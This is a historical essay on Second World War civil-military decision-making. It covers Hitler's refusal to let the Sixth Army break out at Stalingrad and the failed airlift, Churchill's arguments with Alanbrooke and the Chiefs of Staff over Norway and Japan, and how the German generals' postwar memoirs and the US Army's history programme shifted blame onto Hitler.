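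Hayward (1997), in *Stalingrad*, reconstructs the argument of the next few days from the diaries of air force commanders. The airmen at the front were the first to object. On the 21st General Martin Fiebig, whose aircraft would have to fly in the supplies, telephoned the Sixth Army and told Paulus and his chief of staff, Arthur Schmidt, that supplying an entire army by air was impossible. His superior, General Wolfram von Richthofen, spent that night telephoning everyone he could reach with the same message, but nobody would put him through to Hitler. The next day another air force general, Wolfgang Pickert, urged Schmidt to break out at once. Schmidt replied that the army lacked the fuel, would have to leave 15,000 sick and wounded behind, and had orders to stay. He said of supply by air that "it simply has to be done."

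Paulus wavered between holding his position and breaking out. In a message on 22 November, which Lippman quotes at Warfare History Network, he reported that his fuel was almost gone and he had food for six days. But he also told Hitler that he intended to hold if he could close his southern front and enough supplies came by air, and he asked for freedom to decide if those conditions failed. The following night he asked again, more firmly, and added that all five of his corps commanders agreed that the army must break out.

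General Maximilian von Weichs, who commanded Army Group B, gave a clearer warning. Persuaded by Richthofen, he reported that aircraft could deliver only a tenth of the army's essential needs, and that a breakout was the only option even though the army would lose a great deal of equipment. Kurt Zeitzler, Halder's successor as chief of the general staff, passed these warnings on and argued for them. Hitler told him to stop listening to defeatists.

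Other officers advised Hitler against an immediate breakout. Wilhelm Keitel, his senior staff officer, repeated that the Volga must be held. Jodl wanted to keep the summer's gains at least until a relief attempt had been made. The most influential was Field Marshal Erich von Manstein, whom Hitler had just put in charge of rescuing the Sixth Army. On 24 November Manstein wrote that a breakout was the safest course, but he did not support an immediate one. He thought a relief operation could start in early December if the promised reinforcements came, and that the army could still break out if they did not. Hitler proudly showed this assessment to Zeitzler as proof that his best general agreed with him. Early that morning, however, Hitler had already ordered Paulus to stay, so Manstein's advice did not cause the decision.

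Hitler overrode the men closest to the problem, but he could cite Manstein, Jodl and two heads of the air force in his support, so it is wrong to say simply that he ignored his generals. Like Stalin at Kharkov six months earlier, he had to choose between advisers, and he chose the ones who agreed with him. Between 20 and 23 November he was at his house in the Alps and then on a train, and he spoke to no commander from the front.

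### Göring's promise

Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, gave Hitler his own assurance on 21 or 22 November, before studying any figures. He later told a friend that Hitler had said the Sixth Army was lost if the air force could not do it, so he could only agree. Within hours Jeschonnek discovered that his calculations were wrong, because the supply containers known as "250 kg" and "1,000 kg" were named after the bombs they replaced and held only about two-thirds of those weights. He asked Göring to tell Hitler. Göring forbade him to mention it, repeated his promise to Hitler and left for Paris, where he visited art dealers for four days.

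In Zeitzler's postwar account, he confronted Göring in front of Hitler and asked whether he knew how many tons the army needed each day. Göring did not know but said his staff officers did. Zeitzler gave the figures, Göring said he could manage them, and Zeitzler called this a lie. Historians have usually put the scene just before Hitler's decision, but Hayward puts it at about 27 November, three days after the airlift order. His evidence for Göring's movements comes partly from David Irving, a Holocaust denier with a record of distorting evidence, but Richthofen's diary also places Göring in Paris on 25 November. If Hayward is right, nobody asked Göring in front of Hitler whether he knew the army's daily needs until it was too late to affect the decision.

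The men at Demyansk had needed 300 tons of supplies a day, so the force at Stalingrad, two and a half times as large, would need about 750. At Demyansk the air force had committed almost 500 transport aircraft to have about 150 flying on a given day, and it had met very little opposition in the air. On 25 November Richthofen had 298 transports in his whole command and thought he needed 500. Only 30 were ready for Stalingrad that day, and nine of them flew.

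| The Stalingrad airlift | Tons a day |
|---|---|
| The Sixth Army's first request | 750 |
| Its reduced request, a few days later | 500 |
| Göring's promise (accounts differ) | 300 to 600 |
| The most Richthofen thought possible in late December | 200 |
| Average delivered, 1–23 December | 90 |
| Average delivered, first three weeks of January | 120 |

The air force reached 300 tons on only one day, 7 December. This was partly because of fog and ice, but the airmen had also predicted bad weather. By December pathologists were finding that soldiers had died of undernourishment, exhaustion and cold.

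### The relief attempt and the surrender

Soviet attacks along the river Chir tied down the divisions Manstein had meant to use for a second thrust in his relief operation, and on 12 December he started with two armoured divisions. Hitler held back a third armoured division for a day before releasing it, because he feared a Soviet attack on the Italians farther north. That attack came on 16 December and within four days had opened a gap 100 miles wide behind Manstein's left flank.

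On 19 December the relief force reached the river Mishkova, 35 miles from the Sixth Army. Manstein told Hitler that it probably could not get any closer and asked him to order a breakout. Hitler refused to abandon the city. He had heard that Paulus's vehicles had fuel for only 18 miles, and two days later Schmidt put the figure at 12. Schmidt and Paulus themselves regarded leaving Stalingrad as a last resort.

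On 23 December Paulus asked Manstein by teletype, "Do you empower me to begin the preparations?" and warned that he could not reverse them once they began. Manstein replied that he could not give that authority that day. Paulus wanted six days to prepare and 300,000 gallons of fuel. Manstein could have given the order against Hitler's wishes, as Guderian or Hoepner might have done, but by then probably not many men would have got through. On 26 December Paulus reported that his army was too weak to break out unless somebody first opened a supply corridor to it.

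The army had a better chance of breaking out in the last week of November, when the Soviet ring was new and the soldiers had not yet spent a month starving. Even then, the army was short of fuel, would have lost most of its heavy weapons, and might have lost many thousands of men on the open steppe.

Soviet armies began the final attack on 10 January, after Paulus had rejected two demands to surrender. They took the better of his two airstrips on the 12th and the other on the night of the 21st. On 22 January he told Hitler that more than 12,000 wounded were without care and asked what orders he should give to men who had no ammunition. Hitler answered that surrender was out of the question. On the 28th Paulus's army stopped feeding its wounded so that the rest could fight. Soviet troops captured Paulus on 31 January, a day after Hitler had made him a field marshal, and the last corps surrendered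 on 2 February.

In *Stalingrad, the Turning Point*, Ziemke puts German losses in the pocket at somewhat over 200,000, in addition to 30,000 wounded whom the air force flew out. The Russians counted more than 91,000 prisoners. According to Hayward, about 6,000 of them returned to Germany.

### Did the Sixth Army cover the retreat from the Caucasus?

Hitler told Paulus on 22 January that the Sixth Army's endurance had made it possible to build a new front. The serious version of this argument concerns Army Group A, which was deep in the Caucasus and whose main railway ran through Rostov. Its left wing was 350 miles from the city, while the Soviet forces on the Don were within about 150 miles of it. If the Soviets had taken Rostov, they would have cut off a second, larger German force. According to this argument, by holding on, the Sixth Army kept the besiegers away from Rostov until Army Group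 A could get back.

Soviet deployments give this some support. On 28 November the Soviet command had 94 divisions and brigades around the Sixth Army and only 49 facing the broken German and Romanian forces outside the pocket, with no more than 20 of those 49 in the line (*Stalingrad, Finale*). Ziemke accepts that the Sixth Army did a valuable service by tying down several hundred thousand men.

But the argument doesn't justify the November decision, because there was no retreat from the Caucasus to cover at the time. Hitler did not order even Army Group A's exposed wing to pull back until 28 December, and afterwards he seemed to welcome delays. On 2 January Manstein complained that for weeks nobody had done anything about moving out the wounded and the heavy equipment. Hitler gave other reasons for holding Stalingrad. He wrote to Manstein on 26 November that leaving would give up the "most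 substantial achievement" of the summer and that retaking the city in 1943 would require even greater sacrifices. On 12 December he told Zeitzler that abandoning it would mean giving up the whole point of the campaign.

The argument is stronger as a defence of fighting on in January. By then the army could not escape, and the Soviet forces around it still had 281,000 men and 250 tanks by their own count. If Paulus had accepted the surrender terms on 8 or 9 January, those Soviet forces could have begun moving west while Army Group A was still withdrawing. But they would have been of limited use in a race to Rostov. Most of the Soviet armour had left the siege soon after the ring closed, and the remaining infantry was worn out and well below strength. By 19 January Manstein had improvised a front along the Donets and the Manich. It is hard to see what Paulus's men were still protecting in the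 last ten days, when he was reporting stretches of front without living defenders.

The Sixth Army's stand at Stalingrad should also be compared with a timely withdrawal, which Ziemke points out would have given the Germans 20 more divisions on the southern front that winter. Those divisions would have arrived without much of their artillery and with Soviet troops following them. Even so, the best way to protect Army Group A in November was to start withdrawing it then, with the survivors of the Sixth Army helping to hold the flank. Hitler's refusal to let either force retreat created much of the emergency that he later praised the Sixth Army for relieving.

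### The lesson of the first winter

Hayward writes that Hitler believed his "iron will" had saved his eastern armies in the winter of 1941 and would do so again. Ziemke argues in *Stalingrad, the Encirclement* that Hitler had found rigid defence to be the one response to adversity that suited his personality. Both are inferring a motive. Hitler also had public promises to keep, and he might have refused to leave a city named after Stalin even without the precedent of the halt order. But he called the pocket "Fortress Stalingrad", told Zeitzler that fortress troops had a duty to withstand sieges, and lectured him on firmness of character, all of which suggests he thought he had seen this method work before.

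The habit of refusing retreats had spread beyond Hitler. On the second day of the Soviet attack, the commander of the Fourth Panzer Army wanted to pull back a Romanian corps, but Army Group B refused on the grounds that the Romanians would not stop once they started. Halder had repeated the same argument to Kluge the winter before.

Hitler's halt order before Moscow stated the conditions it depended on: retreating would have cost the heavy weapons, there was no line to retreat to, and reinforcements were coming by a railway that still ran, though badly. Soviet troops had threatened to surround the army group but never managed it. At Stalingrad, retreating would still have cost the heavy weapons, which was one of Schmidt's arguments for staying. But the army was surrounded, the railway was cut, and the promised help consisted of a few divisions that would take weeks to arrive. The army now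 depended on supplies flown in, and standing firm could not increase them. Jeschonnek likewise misapplied the precedent of Demyansk, remembering that the airlift there had worked but forgetting how few men it had fed.

Hitler also seems to have forgotten the retreats of the first winter. He had let Army Group North leave Tikhvin two days before the halt order, given up Kaluga, and ordered a general retreat in January. His generals had retreated many more times without asking. Anyone who looked only at the orders and the army's survival would have credited the orders with what the generals had achieved by disobeying them.

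Inside a closed ring, commanders had much less room to correct him in that way. General Walther von Seydlitz tried on the night of 23 November. He began pulling his divisions back from the northern edge of the pocket, believing that Hitler would have to accept a withdrawal that had already happened. Hitler demanded an explanation, and Weichs covered for Seydlitz by claiming that the troops had moved to prepared positions to free a division. Hitler did not believe this, but he suspected Paulus rather than Seydlitz. He removed the northern front from Paulus's direct responsibility and made Seydlitz personally responsible for holding it.

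## 1941–1945: Churchill and Alanbrooke

When Churchill became prime minister in May 1940, he also took the new post of Minister of Defence. The post came with a small staff of officers under General Ismay, but no ministry. Chamberlain had tried putting a separate minister between himself and the Chiefs of Staff, but that minister considered himself "a fifth wheel to the coach". Churchill dealt with the Chiefs directly, almost every day.

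Other ministers soon dropped out of most strategic decisions, as *Grand Strategy* (Ehrman, 1956), the British official history of wartime strategy, describes. The Defence Committee, in which senior ministers discussed operations with the Chiefs, met 76 times in 1941 and only 14 times in 1943. In the last two years of the war the full War Cabinet debated just one question of strategy, the bombing of French railways. The Chiefs met 573 times in 1942. Ismay sat with them as a full member and spent much of his time explaining the Chiefs and Churchill to each other.

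The Chiefs also had their own staff. When Churchill or a commander abroad proposed an operation, the Chiefs normally passed it to the Joint Planning Staff, officers of all three services who worked out what troops, ships and aircraft it would need. Other committees supplied intelligence and, later in the war, advice on supply. The planners reported to the Chiefs, who argued the matter out with Churchill and then sent the orders. So before one of Churchill's ideas became an operation, the planners had to calculate in writing what forces it required. The admirals he consulted in January 1915 had hardly begun to do this.

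Alan Brooke, who became Lord Alanbrooke after the war, succeeded Dill as head of the army in December 1941 and began chairing the Chiefs' meetings in March 1942. His colleagues were Sir Charles Portal, head of the air force, and Pound, whom Admiral Sir Andrew Cunningham replaced in October 1943. Ehrman credits Brooke with a clear mind and a strong but controlled temper, and writes that he usually bore the brunt when the Chiefs opposed Churchill.

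Brooke wrote up his diary at night. On 4 December 1941, in his first week in the job, he wrote of Churchill, "God knows where we would be without him", and added that God also knew where Britain would go with him. In *People, ideas, machines VI*, Cummings prints this beside Brooke's remark that Churchill preferred intuition and impulse to planned strategy. That remark begins "As I was to find out", so Brooke must have added it later, but he had already formed much the same opinion by 4 December.

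### Northern Norway

Churchill remained interested in Norway after the defeat there in 1940, and in October 1941 he wanted to capture Trondheim. He proposed this to the Chiefs, then to Brooke, who was still commanding the army at home, and then to General Andrew McNaughton, who commanded the Canadian troops in England. None of them took up the idea, because they saw no way to give the landing enough air cover.

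On 27 May 1942 Churchill offered the Chiefs a different plan, Operation Jupiter. German aircraft based in far northern Norway were attacking supply convoys to Russia. He proposed to send out one or two divisions as if they were another convoy for Archangel, then turn them south to seize the airfields. Bombers would then fly in from Scotland, and fighters from Murmansk or a carrier. He developed the scheme in a memorandum that the National Archives date to 2 June. A second wave would bring supplies for three or four months, and most of the troops would spend the Arctic winter living in their ships.

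Churchill made a serious argument that Britain could not match the Germans on the French coast that year but could land a superior force in the Arctic. He asked whether it might be better to land without fighters where the enemy was weak than with fighters where the enemy was strong. He wrote that the risk that "a fifth of the soldiers may be shot on the way" did not rule out an attack, so long as the rest did the job.

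The planners' first draft, which the Chiefs discussed with Churchill on 8 June, showed that the force would have to occupy ten airfields, not the two he had assumed. Pound thought the operation would need so much shipping that the convoys to Russia would probably have to stop. Portal pointed out that bad weather already protected the convoys from most air attack in winter, so capturing the airfields would add little protection then. Brooke thought Britain would have to occupy the whole coast from Petsamo to Narvik or deny it to the Germans, though he was willing to consider a smaller attack with the Russians near Petsamo.

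Churchill told them to go on planning. A week later the planners advised strongly against Jupiter, because it threatened nothing vital to Germany and the roads south were too poor for an advance. He again ordered plans. In early July the Chiefs reported that they had failed to find "any satisfactory solution", and the Cabinet agreed that Britain should undertake Jupiter if anyone could devise a sound and sensible plan. In practice this left the decision with the people who would judge whether a plan was sound, although it seemed to support Churchill.

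McNaughton then spent a month on the plan. He concluded that Britain would need five divisions, four battleships, a carrier and fifteen cruisers, that the odds against suitable weather were about six to one, and that the result might be a military disaster. Even if the landings succeeded, the Germans could attack from Finland and cut the railways from Russia's Arctic ports. Churchill read this in September and wanted McNaughton to take the plan to Stalin, but he dropped that idea when the Canadian government objected. He kept asking for reports on the plan. The National Archives hold a file on Jupiter that runs to September 1943, by which time the staff were comparing it with the invasion of Normandy. In February 1944 Churchill remarked that Britain ought to have liberated Norway the year before.

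Churchill gave way, though he never said he had been wrong. Nobody can know whether five divisions were necessary, and officers who dislike a plan may well overestimate what it needs. But Portal's objection about the winter and McNaughton's about the railways did not depend on the size of the force, and Churchill had no good answer to either. The plan had taken up much of the Chiefs' time for six weeks in the summer of 1942. It was useful as a deception, because Hitler had long expected a British landing in the Arctic, and rumours of one helped hide preparations for the Allied landings in North Africa that November.

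### The quarrel over Japan

The argument over Japan lasted longer and came closer to breaking up the partnership. Ehrman follows it almost week by week in an earlier volume of the official *History of the Second World War* (1956). At the Cairo conference in late 1943, the British and American Chiefs provisionally agreed that part of the British fleet should join the Americans in the Pacific during 1944. After Germany's defeat, four or more British divisions would follow and fight alongside the Australians. Churchill approved the conference report that mentioned this, but later complained that neither he nor Anthony Eden, the Foreign Secretary, had known about the discussions.

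Churchill wanted to keep the fleet in the Indian Ocean and use it to land an army on the northern tip of Sumatra, in Operation Culverin, as a step towards Malaya. Britain already had bases in India, whereas in Australia it would have to build new ones at the end of a much longer sea route. Japan had taken Malaya and Singapore from Britain in 1942, and Churchill thought that if the Americans won the war by themselves, they would claim the main say in the region's future. Eden and the other ministers he consulted agreed. The Chiefs replied that the first mortal blow to Japan would come from the Pacific and that Britain should have a part in it.

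On 23 February 1944 the planners reported that Culverin was impossible that year, and that Britain could manage it in March 1945 only if Germany had surrendered by October 1944. Churchill distrusted their figures. He had been angry since Admiral Lord Louis Mountbatten, the commander in South-East Asia, asked for 50,000 men to attack 5,000 Japanese in the Andaman Islands. Churchill said the Americans managed with two and a half attackers to each defender. Mountbatten answered that they had used six to one at Guadalcanal and nearly seven to one at Munda.

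Churchill had some reason to be suspicious, since in mid-February the staffs produced three different estimates for Culverin in three days. But Ehrman thinks Churchill's scrutiny was partly to blame. Mountbatten's headquarters knew he would go through its numbers and sent low ones because it was anxious not to seem to ask for too much. Churchill then quoted these against the higher figures from London. A leader known to want a small number may be given one, and he will then base his next questions on it.

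The two sides met three times on 25 February, and Brooke wrote that night that he was exhausted after seven and a half hours with Churchill, most of them spent arguing. On 4 March Ismay warned Churchill in writing that the Chiefs might resign, which would be "little short of catastrophic" with the invasion of France three months away. As a way out, he suggested that Churchill announce that the question could not be settled on military grounds alone and that political considerations must prevail. Ismay thought the Chiefs would accept this loyally and start planning.

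Churchill brought several ministers to a meeting on 8 March, and Brooke called their arguments "puerile" in his diary, as Cummings quotes it. The meeting was still useful because both sides conceded that they did not know enough about shipping or Australian ports. On 20 March Churchill sent the Chiefs a rebuke. According to the Churchill Archives Centre, which has a draft from the day before, he felt it his duty to give "certain rulings", including that Britain's main effort against Japan would stay in the Bay of Bengal. Brooke wrote the next day that the document was full of false statements and that all three Chiefs should resign rather than accept it. In a telegram published as *Bruce to Curtin*, Stanley Bruce, Australia's High Commissioner in London, told his prime minister that the situation was very delicate and that serious trouble between Churchill and the Chiefs would be catastrophic.

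Nobody resigned, because Churchill did not enforce his ruling. The Americans had also weakened both sides' cases. Roosevelt had told Churchill on 13 March that the Pacific campaign would probably not need British ships before the summer of 1945, and on 21 March the American Chiefs refused to support a landing on Sumatra. Churchill directed the planning of Culverin himself over the next few weeks, and the planned operation shrank. The British Chiefs meanwhile turned to a compromise, an advance from Australia towards Borneo.

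By 6 July most of the ministers had accepted this compromise, but Churchill refused to approve it and asked for a landing on Simalur, an island off Sumatra. Brooke described that day's meeting as the worst the Chiefs had ever had with him, and wrote that Churchill was tired and had been drinking. They settled the matter on 8 and 9 August. Britain would offer its fleet to the Americans for the main operations against Japan, and the army would stay in South-East Asia and try to take Rangoon from the sea and air. By then the Chiefs preferred to send the ships to the south-west Pacific, while Churchill and the ministers wanted them in the main battle. Roosevelt accepted the offer in September.

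Both sides had given way. The fleet went to the Pacific, as the Chiefs had first proposed, and the army stayed where Churchill wanted it, but he never got his landing on Sumatra. It is hard to say whose strategy was better. In February the planners had expected to invade Japan in the autumn of 1946 at the earliest, and Churchill had replied that nobody could accurately forecast a campaign so far ahead. Japan surrendered in August 1945, before either strategy could have made much difference to the result.

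### Did Churchill overrule the Chiefs?

Ismay's claim that Churchill never overruled the Chiefs on a purely military question looks weaker given Ismay's own advice of 4 March, when he proposed that Churchill overrule them and call the question political. It was partly political, since the future of Malaya was at stake, but the fairer test is whether Churchill imposed decisions that the Chiefs opposed, including those he called political. People usually cite three cases against him, and the Chiefs were not the same men in all three.

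| | Head of the army | Head of the navy | Head of the air force | Commander in the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece, February–April 1941 | Dill | Pound | Portal | General Sir Archibald Wavell |
| Ships to Singapore, October–December 1941 | Dill, then Brooke | Pound | Portal | Admiral Sir Tom Phillips (fleet) |
| Dodecanese, September–November 1943 | Brooke | Pound, then Cunningham | Portal | General Sir Henry Maitland Wilson |

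In early 1941 Dill told Churchill that the Middle East had no troops to spare for Greece, which Germany was about to attack, and Churchill lost his temper. But he sent Dill and Eden to Cairo to look into it, and on 20 February he telegraphed Eden not to feel bound to the enterprise if it seemed likely to be another Norwegian fiasco. Dill, Eden and Wavell all recommended sending troops. The War Cabinet agreed, and the Germans drove them out of Greece in April. Dill's change of mind may owe something to pressure, since everyone knew Churchill had wanted to help Greece, but the advice was still his own and Churchill had given him a real chance to say no.

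The ships are a stronger case. In October 1941 Churchill wanted to send a modern battleship east to deter Japan, and Eden backed him. Pound wanted to keep his newest battleships at home in case the German *Tirpitz* put to sea, and to build up a larger fleet of older ships in the Indian Ocean. After two meetings of the Defence Committee he agreed that the *Prince of Wales* should sail as far as Cape Town, where they would reconsider. She went on to Singapore with the battlecruiser *Repulse*, apparently without that review, and Japanese aircraft sank both on 10 December. Historians disagree about how far the Admiralty itself chose the last stage of the voyage, but Pound had objected on naval grounds to sending her at all, and Churchill pressed him until he agreed.

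In September 1943, when Italy surrendered, Churchill urged Wilson to seize the Italian-held Dodecanese islands in the Aegean. The Chiefs did not oppose the first small landings. But the Germans kept Rhodes and could attack the other islands at will from its airfields. They captured Kos in early October. Churchill then demanded an assault on Rhodes, which would have taken troops and landing craft from Italy. Brooke opposed this and wrote on 8 October that he could no longer control Churchill. Churchill appealed to Roosevelt, but Roosevelt and the Allied commanders in the Mediterranean refused. The Germans captured Leros and its British garrison in November. Churchill did not overrule Brooke over Rhodes, but the Americans stopped him, and Brooke might not have managed it alone.

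Ismay's claim also leaves out the commanders below the Chiefs. In May 1941 Wavell wanted to negotiate with a hostile government in Iraq. Churchill and the Chiefs made him send a relief force, and it succeeded within the month.

The claim is therefore roughly true for the years when Brooke led the Chiefs, but doubtful for 1941. That year Churchill sent the tanks to Egypt and the *Prince of Wales* to the east against the initial advice of the service concerned. Pound and Dill usually objected separately and then accepted less than they had asked for, while Brooke's committee held to its refusals as a group.

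### What it cost

A sceptic could say that the Chiefs did this in spite of the arrangement. The argument about Japan ran from January to August 1944, through the last preparations for Normandy and the landing. Ehrman found that the Chiefs met almost daily but seldom had time to discuss strategy as such. On 10 July 1944, their agenda also included policy towards Ethiopia and the bombing of Monaco.

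The hours were hard on everyone, and Dill left office worn out. The National WWII Museum's *The Words of War* describes one evening in the months before Normandy when Brooke gave a dinner for Eisenhower and others, then went back at half past ten to persuade Churchill to alter a telegram. He expected "a holy row", but a message from Roosevelt made most of the argument unnecessary. By midnight he was "dog tired". This was a poor way to use the head of the army. Tired men make worse decisions, though nobody has shown that these hours caused a particular mistake.

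Much of what people know about these scenes comes from Brooke, whose diaries did not appear in full until 2001, as yubik notes in *Breakdown and Resolution (1943)*. A review published by the International Churchill Society (2015) calls the diaries "sometimes petulant" and suggests that Brooke used them to let off steam, which helps explain why he seems pettier in them than he did as a field marshal. His judgments of character should therefore be read with caution. On 10 September 1944 he wrote of Churchill that he had never admired and despised a man so much at the same time, but that may have been a passing mood. His account of who wanted what is more reliable, because the official papers show the same disagreements in cooler language.

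### Why it worked

The staff papers Brooke brought mattered more than his temper. Churchill argued better than any of his generals, and one general's refusal was only an opinion. He found it much harder to argue with a count of ten airfields or a lack of landing craft. He also read what the planners wrote and answered it point by point, which gave both sides a fair chance of finding bad assumptions. The main weakness was that the numbers could be skewed towards what Churchill wanted, as Mountbatten's were.

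The Chiefs could refuse Churchill safely, because the worst he could do was dismiss them. In the spring of 1944 he could hardly do even that, since losing all three on the eve of Normandy would have alarmed Parliament and the Americans. Stalin's generals had no such protection. Churchill also chose Brooke knowing he was stubborn, having lost a written argument to him about the invasion exercise in 1941, and kept him until the end.

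The Americans were also an accidental check on Churchill, who needed their consent for any large operation because they controlled most of the landing craft and, by 1944, most of the troops. Ehrman attributes much of the system's success to the particular people in it and warns that the same arrangement might not work again. When Clement Attlee became prime minister in July 1945, the Defence Committee started to come back into use.

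## After 1945: the German generals' account of Hitler's war

Churchill published his own account of his arguments with the Chiefs of Staff, but Hitler killed himself in April 1945, so accounts of his arguments with his generals came mostly from the generals. In their version, a skilled and apolitical officer corps had served a madman who ignored its advice and so lost the war. They spread this story through a pamphlet, several popular memoirs and a history programme that the US Army ran until 1961. Parts of it are true, but their own wartime papers contradict much of the rest.

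### Halder's pamphlet and the memoirs

Franz Halder, whom Hitler had dismissed as the army's chief of staff in September 1942, made the case most bluntly in his 63-page pamphlet *Hitler als Feldherr* ("Hitler as Warlord", 1949). Berlin shops reportedly sold out of it at once. Reuters' *Hitler Lost the War*, a news report from June 1949, lists Halder's charges. He argued that Hitler had let the British escape from Dunkirk, sent too much to Rommel in North Africa, and lost two months in the Balkans before attacking the Soviet Union. Hitler had then refused to issue winter clothing because he expected to win in two months, and had diverted the forces needed to finish the campaign. At Stalingrad he had forbidden Paulus to fight his way out, for reasons of prestige. Reuters remarked that readers could take the pamphlet as an argument that Germany would have won if Hitler had left the war to the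 General Staff.

English-speaking readers had read similar complaints a year earlier in *The Other Side of the Hill*, by the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart. He had interviewed captured German generals, who spoke mostly from memory and had little reason to volunteer their own mistakes. He later wrote forewords to the English editions of Guderian's *Panzer Leader* (1952) and Manstein's *Lost Victories* (1958).

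These memoirs sold widely in the United States. Smelser and Davies, in *The Myth of the Eastern Front*, compare their effect to the "lost cause" story of the American Civil War, in which the defeated South's version of events prevailed in many history books. Smelser and Davies do not dismiss the memoirs entirely, and Long's *The Value of Hitler's Brilliant Generals* quotes their judgement that Guderian and Manstein mixed "half-truths, lies, omissions, and distortions" with truth.

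### The US Army's history programme

Meanwhile the US Army gave former German officers typists, translators and maps to help them write their own history of the war. Krug (2009), in *Holding down the Fort?*, traces the project to July 1945, when the War Department sent a small commission to Europe to question senior prisoners for the official American history. That month, less than three months after the surrender, the Americans secretly recorded Field Marshal Wilhelm Ritter von Leeb telling Guderian and another general to stress in their answers that the German officer had only done his duty. The three men also wanted the Americans to know that "a single brain should be responsible for this catastrophe".

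In January 1946 the army set up a permanent section to organise the interviews, and the prisoners were soon writing whole studies. At first these covered only campaigns against American troops. That autumn Washington cabled to ask for studies of the Russian front as well, explaining that the information was "not desired primarily for historical purposes". The Americans had begun to think about a war with the Soviet Union, and the Germans had spent four years fighting the Red Army. In 1947 Lucius Clay, the American military governor in Germany, tried to close the project, but Dwight Eisenhower, then the US Army's chief of staff, wanted it to continue.

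By 1961 the programme had produced more than 2,500 studies, and at times over 600 German officers were taking part. Readers included American military schools, the CIA and NATO's headquarters in Europe, according to *Schlussbetrachtung*, the conclusion of a German history of the programme. The West German army received copies of all the studies at the end of the 1950s.

Senior German officers controlled what the others wrote. From 1946 German review boards read each manuscript before the Americans saw it and could demand changes. In March 1947 Field Marshal Georg von Küchler circulated guidelines at the camp in Garmisch, where prisoners were writing about the Russian campaign. He told them to create a monument to their troops and never to incriminate superiors, comrades or subordinates. Küchler had his own reasons for discretion, and in 1948 an American court sentenced him to twenty years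 in prison for war crimes and crimes against humanity.

In 1948 the army released most of the writers and hired eight former staff officers as a "Control Group" to supervise them, with Halder in charge. Halder assigned the topics, chose the authors and evaluated each study before delivering it. He picked colleagues who thought as he did. One of them, Alfred Toppe, wrote that outsiders "might have harmed the cause itself".

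General Lothar Rendulic, who wrote for the programme, put "Blunders of the High Command, especially Adolf Hitler" at the head of his list of causes in *A Reflection on the Causes of the German Defeat*. He included Hitler's exaggerated belief in holding territory, which he traced to the First World War. He may well have been right about that, but an officer who listed different causes would have needed the review boards' approval.

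Many of the early studies also rested on weak evidence. In the preface to the army's guide to the collection, dated June 1954 and preserved by the Online Archive of California, the army's chief historian in Europe conceded that contributors had at first relied largely on memory. They gradually received more captured German files, but civilian historians could not see these until the late 1950s. So for over a decade, independent scholars could not check the studies against the German army's records. They could not check them against Soviet records either, because Moscow kept its archives closed, as Schwarz points out in *It's time to revise your understanding of the war*.

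The Americans in charge of the German studies were poorly placed to challenge the men who wrote them. Most were younger and more junior than the Germans, had never held a large command, and did not stay in the post long enough to learn the campaigns. Many also shared the Germans' fear of the Soviet Union and their view of soldiers as unpolitical professionals. The historical office had its own reason not to challenge the Germans, since demand for their studies helped it survive budget cuts. In 1994 and 1995 Peter Tsouras, a retired American lieutenant colonel, republished seven of the studies with introductions that blamed Hitler's unqualified interference for the defeat and left out the army's crimes.

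### The generals' claims and their wartime papers

Küchler, Halder and other senior officers wanted the studies to blame Hitler alone for the war and the defeat. But Megargee finds that in 1941 the generals broadly agreed with Hitler about invading the Soviet Union. Most of them thought the country was a deadly long-term threat, but also so rotten that one strong blow would bring it down. They planned to destroy the Red Army near the frontier and expected to finish in eleven to fourteen weeks, including three weeks of rest and refitting.

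The invasion began on 22 June, so even the longer estimate ran out at the end of September. Halder's charge about winter clothing therefore applies to the army's planners as well as Hitler. The army had winter clothing, but in early December it was in depots in Poland. Trains and trucks could not bring it forward, and during the autumn the army had used its available transport for fuel and ammunition.

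The staff made its worst errors in its own professional work. German intelligence estimated the Red Army at 2 million men when it had more than 5 million, and did not expect it to have the reserves to replace its first losses. On 11 August Halder noted that the planners had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. The supply plan was just as optimistic. The objectives lay 1,000 to 1,500 kilometres away, Soviet railways used a different gauge, and the army relied on trucks to cover the shortfall in rail transport. It lost the use of at least a quarter of its transport vehicles in the first month.

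Huntington wanted politicians to defer to officers on questions like these. Hitler later overruled his generals often, but he accepted their estimate of the enemy's strength, probably because it matched what he already believed. A leader who probed as Churchill did might have asked how the intelligence staff knew that the Soviets had no reserves.

The memoirs blamed the failure to take Moscow on the turn south to Ukraine, but at the time at least one senior officer credited Hitler with the victory in the south. On 5 October, Eduard Wagner, the army's chief supply officer, wrote that Hitler's military judgement constantly astounded him and that "up until now he has always acted correctly".

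The generals also had less to say about what happened next. Stahel argues in *The Battle for Moscow* that they took the lead in the decisions of November and early December, when the army wore itself out attacking towards Moscow, and that Hitler merely went along. Stahel finds no admission of personal responsibility for those decisions in their memoirs.

On 7 November Hitler told Brauchitsch that Germany could no longer reach the Volga or the Caucasus oilfields that year. The same day Halder sent out the map for his proposed advance beyond Moscow. His real goal was the farther of the map's two lines, which took in Stalingrad and the oil town of Maikop. In his pamphlet eight years later, he accused Hitler of "fantastic plans" for moving a million men across the steppes.

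The generals almost entirely left out their part in the crimes. In November 1945 Halder and several colleagues wrote a memorandum denying that the General Staff bore any responsibility for them. Yet on 27 March 1941 Brauchitsch had told his senior commanders that the troops must see the coming campaign against the Soviet Union as a struggle between races and act "with the necessary harshness". Three days later Hitler told the commanders and staff officers planning the invasion that it would be a war of extermination. Megargee knows of no source from the time that hints at resistance from these officers.

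*The Criminal Generals* (Stahel, 2023) examines four men who led armoured forces in the invasion of the Soviet Union: Guderian, Hoepner, Reinhardt and Rudolf Schmidt. They were among the most active in carrying out the Commissar Order, which required troops to shoot captured Soviet political officers. In well over a hundred surviving letters, none of the four objected to the mass murder of Soviet Jews.

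Omitting the crimes also hid a military cause of the defeat. People in some regions had at first welcomed the Germans as liberators from Stalin. The Germans then starved prisoners, seized food and murdered civilians, a policy that the army's commanders had reinforced with their orders. Resistance grew partly because of this policy, as Soviet soldiers and civilians learned that they were fighting for their lives. Giving the generals more freedom to manoeuvre would not have changed that.

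### Who was left to write the record

Some of the generals' private papers are missing. In *The Letters of the Panzer Generals*, Stahel counts 31 letters from Guderian to his wife between late June and mid-December 1941, or one every five or six days. The collection that reached the German military archive in 2001 has none from between 8 and 25 September, although on 19 September she thanked him for a letter dated the 13th. Hoepner's papers lack a letter he mentioned writing on 25 November. These letters may have been lost by accident. Stahel suspects that Guderian had mentioned the killing of Jews behind his front, though he calls this supposition.

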